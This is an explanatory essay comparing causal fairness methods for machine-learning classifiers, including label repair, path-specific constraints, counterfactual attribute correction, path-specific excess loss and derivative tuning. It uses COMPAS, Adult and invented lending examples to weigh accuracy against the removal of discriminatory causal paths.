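Label repair left the smallest total effect of the three repairs on every dataset, but on COMPAS it greatly reduced accuracy. Predicting that no defendant will reoffend would be right about 54% of the time. The ordinary classifier is 14 percentage points more accurate than that, and the repaired one only five.

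How much this loss of accuracy matters depends on whether the COMPAS labels are correct. A loan officer's refusal can itself be discriminatory, but a COMPAS label is meant to record what a defendant did. If the labels are correct, the classifier trained on repaired labels makes more real mistakes. But the labels depend on arrests, and critics of COMPAS object that the police watch some communities more closely than others. If the labels are biased for this reason, some of the lost accuracy may just be agreement with biased records.

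The accuracy figures for the German credit data are doubtful because they conflict with the precision and recall in the same table of the study. Precision is the share of people predicted to be good risks who are good risks, and recall is the share of good risks the classifier finds. With 70% good risks, the reported precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 72% without repair and 74% with it, which reverses the reported order.

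### What the total effect rewards

The main causal measure in the comparison is the total effect, which counts every path from the sensitive attribute as discrimination, so a method scores worse if it keeps a permissible path. In the loan example, halving the bank's bonuses for race and postcode left a gap of 18 points, partly because income remained permissible. Allocating loans by lottery would score better on this measure because race would have no effect on who received one.

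On COMPAS, the KDD method removed the direct effect of race and kept five more points of accuracy than label repair, but it left a total effect of race almost four times as large. If a court may consider prior convictions, and the indirect effect runs through them, the KDD method was both fairer and more accurate. If the court may not consider them, label repair was fairer. The study describes label repair as removing all causal influence, so its 59% accuracy is the result of closing every path. A repair that treated prior convictions as permissible might lose much less accuracy.

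The reported total effects also look unreliable for some of the other methods, though not for label repair. On Adult, after the resampling method of Kamiran and Calders, the classifier's precision and recall imply that it gave only about 8% of people a favourable prediction. The rates for men and women differed by about two points, yet the study reports a total effect of 14 points. Strong common causes of sex and income could in principle explain this discrepancy, but for the ordinary classifier the gap in rates and the total effect are only about three points apart. The discrepancy weakens Islam and colleagues' conclusion that methods without a causal model often make the causal effects worse.

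Another measure suggests a weakness in label repair. The researchers changed each person's sex in the Adult data and left everything else the same. This changed 7% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 14% of the predictions made after label repair, even though label repair had reduced the direct effect to three points.

The direct effect is an average over women only, while this measure covers everyone. Opposite changes cannot have cancelled out, because a standard logistic regression moves everyone's score in the same direction when sex changes. About a third of the people in Adult are women, so by these figures, changing sex altered the prediction for about a fifth of the men. The hand-solved loan repair had the same fault. It limited the direct effect measured on black applicants, but the effect measured on white applicants grew.

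### Why label repair cannot equalise error rates

Much of the public argument about COMPAS concerns how its errors differ by race. The score was about equally accurate for black and white defendants (67% and 69%). But the news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high-risk, while white reoffenders were wrongly labelled low-risk almost twice as often as black reoffenders. Equalised odds requires a classifier to correctly identify the same share of people with a favourable label in each group, and the same share of people with an unfavourable one.

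Changing the training labels cannot guarantee equal error rates for men and women, because errors arise only once a classifier is trained. Islam and colleagues give an example with 60 male and 40 female university applicants. Sixteen of the men (27%) and ten of the women (25%) are highly qualified, so the labels hardly differ by sex. The classifier recognises 14 of the 16 qualified men (88%) but only 7 of the 10 qualified women (70%). A different classifier trained on the same labels might miss two qualified men and one qualified woman, which would make the rates nearly equal.

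Equal error rates can also be the wrong goal when the labels are discriminatory. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, note that a predictor that reproduces every label always meets this requirement. A classifier that copied every decision of a biased loan officer would meet it, because it would make no errors for either group.

Label repair can still bring error rates closer together as a side effect. On COMPAS, the racial gap in error rates fell from 14 points to 5 among people who did not reoffend and from 25 to 8 among those who did. The gaps narrowed partly because the classifier moved closer to giving everyone the same prediction, which would make error rates equal automatically. Its precision and recall imply that it predicted no reoffending for about 80% of defendants, up from about 60%. On Adult, one gap fell from 9 points to 6, but the other rose from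 8 to 12.

A developer who controls training can pursue equal error rates directly. One method in the comparison trains the classifier together with an adversary, a second model trained to predict a person's race from the classifier's output and the true label. The classifier learns to make accurate predictions that do not help the adversary. On COMPAS, this method left error gaps of three and six points and kept accuracy at 68%. The total effect of race was still 13 points, compared with four after label repair.

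### Speed, data errors and the choice of classifier

The causal methods were among the slowest. Islam and colleagues tested running times on an ordinary laptop processor, using between 100 and 31,000 Adult records and between two and ten attributes. Pre-processing methods generally scaled better with the number of records than with the number of attributes, and the running time of several appeared to grow exponentially as attributes were added. This affects label repair partly because each additional two-valued cause of the decision doubles the number of rows in the table that the program has to adjust.

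The researchers then corrupted the COMPAS training data in three ways. Each time, they altered the records of half of the black defendants but only a tenth of the others, reasoning that records are often worse for disadvantaged groups. First, they swapped people's ages with their numbers of prior convictions. Second, they rescaled the numbers of convictions and added noise to the ages. Third, they deleted values for race and reoffending and filled the gaps using a standard method.

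Methods that work before or during training usually lost 5 to 10% of their accuracy. Those that compare the groups' outcomes, which include path-specific fairness, typically stayed within 5% of their original fairness score, while methods that equalise error rates lost 8 to 20%. Post-processing, which adjusts only finished predictions, was hardly affected by errors in age or convictions because it never uses those attributes.

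Post-processing methods achieved that stability but were on average 2 to 5% less accurate than other methods with the same fairness goal. They also can't distinguish a prediction based on income from one based on postcode, so they are poorly suited to removing the effect along one causal path while keeping it along another.

The researchers combined each method with logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network. The balance between accuracy and fairness varied noticeably with the classifier for pre-processing methods, but only slightly for post-processing. The researchers recommend tuning each classifier separately to the repaired data. The Dutch census results support this advice, since the direct effect there also depended on the classifier.

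### Constraining the model instead of the labels

Nabi and Shpitser leave the records unchanged and limit the path-specific effect when fitting the model. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) describes their method as choosing model parameters that keep this effect within a small range. The fitted model describes a hypothetical, fairer population.

New applicants, however, come from the real population. If women in the fairer model have more savings than real women, a given amount of savings does not indicate the same thing for a real woman as for a woman in the model. Nabi and Shpitser therefore ignore an applicant's own value for any attribute that differs in this way and average over the values possible under the model. Label repair avoids this mismatch because it changes only the labels.

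An invented lender shows what averaging loses. Half of the applicants are men, and the lender predicts a score from sex and savings:

score = 50 + 4 (if male) + 3 × savings in thousands.

Men have average savings of 6,000 and women 4,000. Their average scores are therefore 72 and 62, a gap of ten points. Four points come from the direct path and six from the path through savings. Suppose women have less savings because employers underpaid them, and the user considers both paths impermissible.

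One woman has saved 7,000 and another 2,000, so their ordinary scores are 71 and 56. The lender has no other information about them, so averaging over savings gives both the same score, and the first woman gets no credit for having saved more.

Chiappa and Gillam think the averaging must cover every attribute on an impermissible path, even one whose distribution the constraint left unchanged, because its recorded value still reflects past discrimination. They add that computing the path-specific effect is often impractical in complex models, so Nabi and Shpitser's approach relies on approximations and linear relationships. They also criticise Kilbertus and colleagues' constraint on a linear predictor, which cancels the influence of such an attribute altogether and so discards the same individual information.

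### Correcting a person's attributes

Chiappa and Gillam's own method corrects each applicant's attributes at the time of the prediction. The aim is the decision the person would have received if their sensitive attribute had been different along the impermissible paths only. It works as follows:

1. Fit an equation for each attribute and for the outcome.
2. Calculate how far the person's attributes differ from what the equations predict for someone like them.
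3. Recalculate the attributes with the sensitive attribute changed along the impermissible paths, keeping the person's own differences.
4. Make the prediction from the corrected attributes.

The woman with 7,000 in savings has 3,000 more than the average woman. If she were treated as a man along the path through savings, she would have 3,000 more than the average man, or 9,000. Her corrected score is 50 + 4 + 27 = 81, up from 71. The score of the woman with 2,000 rises from 56 to 66. Both gain ten points, so the difference between their scores stays the same.

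If savings also affected another attribute, such as repayment history, the method would recalculate that attribute too. A direct influence of sex on repayment history could remain in the data if the user considered it permissible.

In a linear model like this one, the correction amounts to adding the path-specific effect to every woman's score. A woman then scores six points more than a man with the same savings, whereas before she scored four points less. A lender in the United States could find this hard to defend, because it treats two applicants with identical finances differently based on sex. The method also requires each applicant's sex at prediction time.

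When the relationships are nonlinear or otherwise more complicated, Chiappa and Gillam use neural networks and approximate inference to estimate the hidden personal differences. But the correction always depends on how those differences would carry over to the other group. The example assumes that a woman who saved 3,000 more than other women would also have saved 3,000 more than other men. No one can confirm this from the records, as with the two marital statuses of one person. With this method, each individual's score depends on the assumption, whereas label repair needs only the average effect.

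### The price of closing a path

Before choosing a method, a user may want to know how much accuracy would be lost by closing each path. Plečko and Bareinboim define the path-specific excess loss as the increase in a predictor's error from closing a path. For each set of closed paths, they look for the most accurate predictor whose effects along those paths are zero. The effects along the open paths must match those in the labels, so the predictor cannot compensate for a closed path by enlarging the effect along an open one.

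Suppose the invented lender's formula gives the exact outcome, and savings have a standard deviation of 2,000 within each sex. The lender closes the direct path by replacing the men's four-point bonus with two points for everyone. Every prediction is then wrong by two points, so the average squared error is 4. To close the path through savings as well, the lender has to ignore savings and give everyone a score of 67, which raises the average squared error by 57, to 61.

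The increase in loss from closing each path depends on the order. Closing the path through savings first raises the loss by 45, and then closing the direct path raises it by another 16. Plečko and Bareinboim average over all possible orders, which here attributes 10 to the direct path and 51 to the path through savings. This average is a Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a total among the factors that jointly produce it. The formulas in their own linear example are somewhat different because its predictors have no constant term, and one term in those formulas is half as large as it should be.

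Of the average squared error of 61, 36 comes from ignoring differences in savings among people of the same sex, and the other 25 comes from removing differences between men and women. If the lender used Chiappa and Gillam's correction and then lowered all scores by five points to restore the average, women would score five points too high and men five points too low, so the average squared error would be only 25. Plečko and Bareinboim would not accept this corrected predictor as fair along both paths, because it treats men and women with the same savings differently. Blocking the path through savings therefore adds much more error under their definition than under Chiappa and Gillam's.

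In the test of label repair on COMPAS, accuracy was measured by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen reoffender as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Closing the indirect path, which runs through prior offences, juvenile offences and the severity of the charge, lowered AUROC by about 12% and reduced the racial gap by five points. Removing the spurious effect, which comes from differences in age and sex between the groups, lowered AUROC by 6% and reduced the gap by three points, a slightly larger reduction per unit of accuracy lost than closing the indirect path achieved. Closing the direct path lowered AUROC very little.

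In a dataset of credit-card customers, removing the indirect effect of sex on predicted default reduced AUROC by 5% and narrowed the gap by only 1.5 points. The direct and spurious effects were already close to zero. In the paper's scenario, the bank decides that it may use customers' financial behaviour and leaves the predictor unchanged.

Accuracy losses like these could help an employer or lender argue that a path is a business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim report that some EU Court of Justice rulings have accepted a loss of accuracy as part of such a justification. But these losses are measured against the recorded labels, so discriminatory labels can make a path seem more useful than it is.

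### Tuning a model's slopes

All the methods so far compare a small number of groups. A sensitive attribute such as age has too many pairs of values to compare one by one. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, published in May 2026, instead limits slopes, meaning how much the prediction changes with a small change in an attribute. A fair predictor has a slope of zero along each impermissible path and the same slope as the data along each permissible path.

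The method first trains an ordinary neural network and then adjusts a copy of it to minimise

change in predictions + λ₁ × impermissible slopes + λ₂ × change in permissible slopes.

The user sets λ₁ and λ₂ according to the importance of each goal. The second penalty is needed because closing one path can distort the others. In one simulation, the outcome had a slope of −1 for the sensitive attribute and 1 for each of two permissible attributes correlated with it. When the researchers penalised only the impermissible slope, it rose to about zero, but the permissible slopes fell from about 1 to about 0.5 because the sensitive attribute's influence had shifted to the correlated attributes. The distortion can differ between attributes. An exact calculation for a linear regression that omits the sensitive attribute gives permissible slopes of 0.4 and 0.8. With both penalties, the permissible slopes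 in the simulation stayed much closer to their original values.

For a prohibited direct path, the paper proves that both goals can be met together only if the permissible attribute has the same effect on the outcome at every value of the sensitive attribute. Otherwise the user has to compromise. The bank would face this conflict if a high income added 40 percentage points to a white applicant's chance of a loan but only 30 to a black applicant's. A predictor that ignored race could use either figure or one in between, but not reproduce both.

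The researchers also tested the method on COMPAS, prohibiting direct effects of race, sex and age but allowing paths through prior offences and the severity of the charge. All the fairness constraints reduced predictive performance. With equal weights on the two goals, the tuned network preserved the permissible slopes much better than the other constrained models but kept slightly more direct influence. For race and sex, small slopes did not always mean a small difference when the researchers switched a person's group. They therefore recommend comparing groups directly for such attributes and using slopes for continuous ones.

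### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on how much of the system the user controls. Label repair suits an organisation that supplies data to others and cannot choose their classifiers. It needs a causal graph and identifiable effects, or at least bounds on them, and someone should still test the predictions. Nabi and Shpitser's constraint and derivative tuning both require control over training. The constraint is most suitable when few useful attributes lie on impermissible paths, because averaging then discards little information. Derivative tuning is better for age or another continuous attribute, if the model is differentiable, as neural networks are. It needs a causal graph but no equations for how each attribute arises.

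Chiappa and Gillam's correction is preferable when discrimination has distorted people's attributes and people with different records should receive different predictions. It requires stronger assumptions than the other methods, and the law must allow the user to consider each applicant's sensitive attribute. The correction would be easier to justify for a test score that coaching is known to raise by a stable amount than for a lifetime's savings.

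Before making any of these choices, a user can use the path-specific excess loss to help decide which paths to close. With direct, indirect and spurious effects, this requires training eight predictors, one for each combination of open and closed paths. Each additional path doubles that number, so measuring the loss separately for each attribute soon takes a lot of computation.

A court that buys a finished risk score cannot use label repair or retrain the model. It could adjust the scores afterwards to equalise error rates, but removing the effect that passes through one attribute would require the supplier's cooperation or a new model. If the court has the defendants' records and a causal graph, it can measure the effect along each path and make the purchase conditional on the results.
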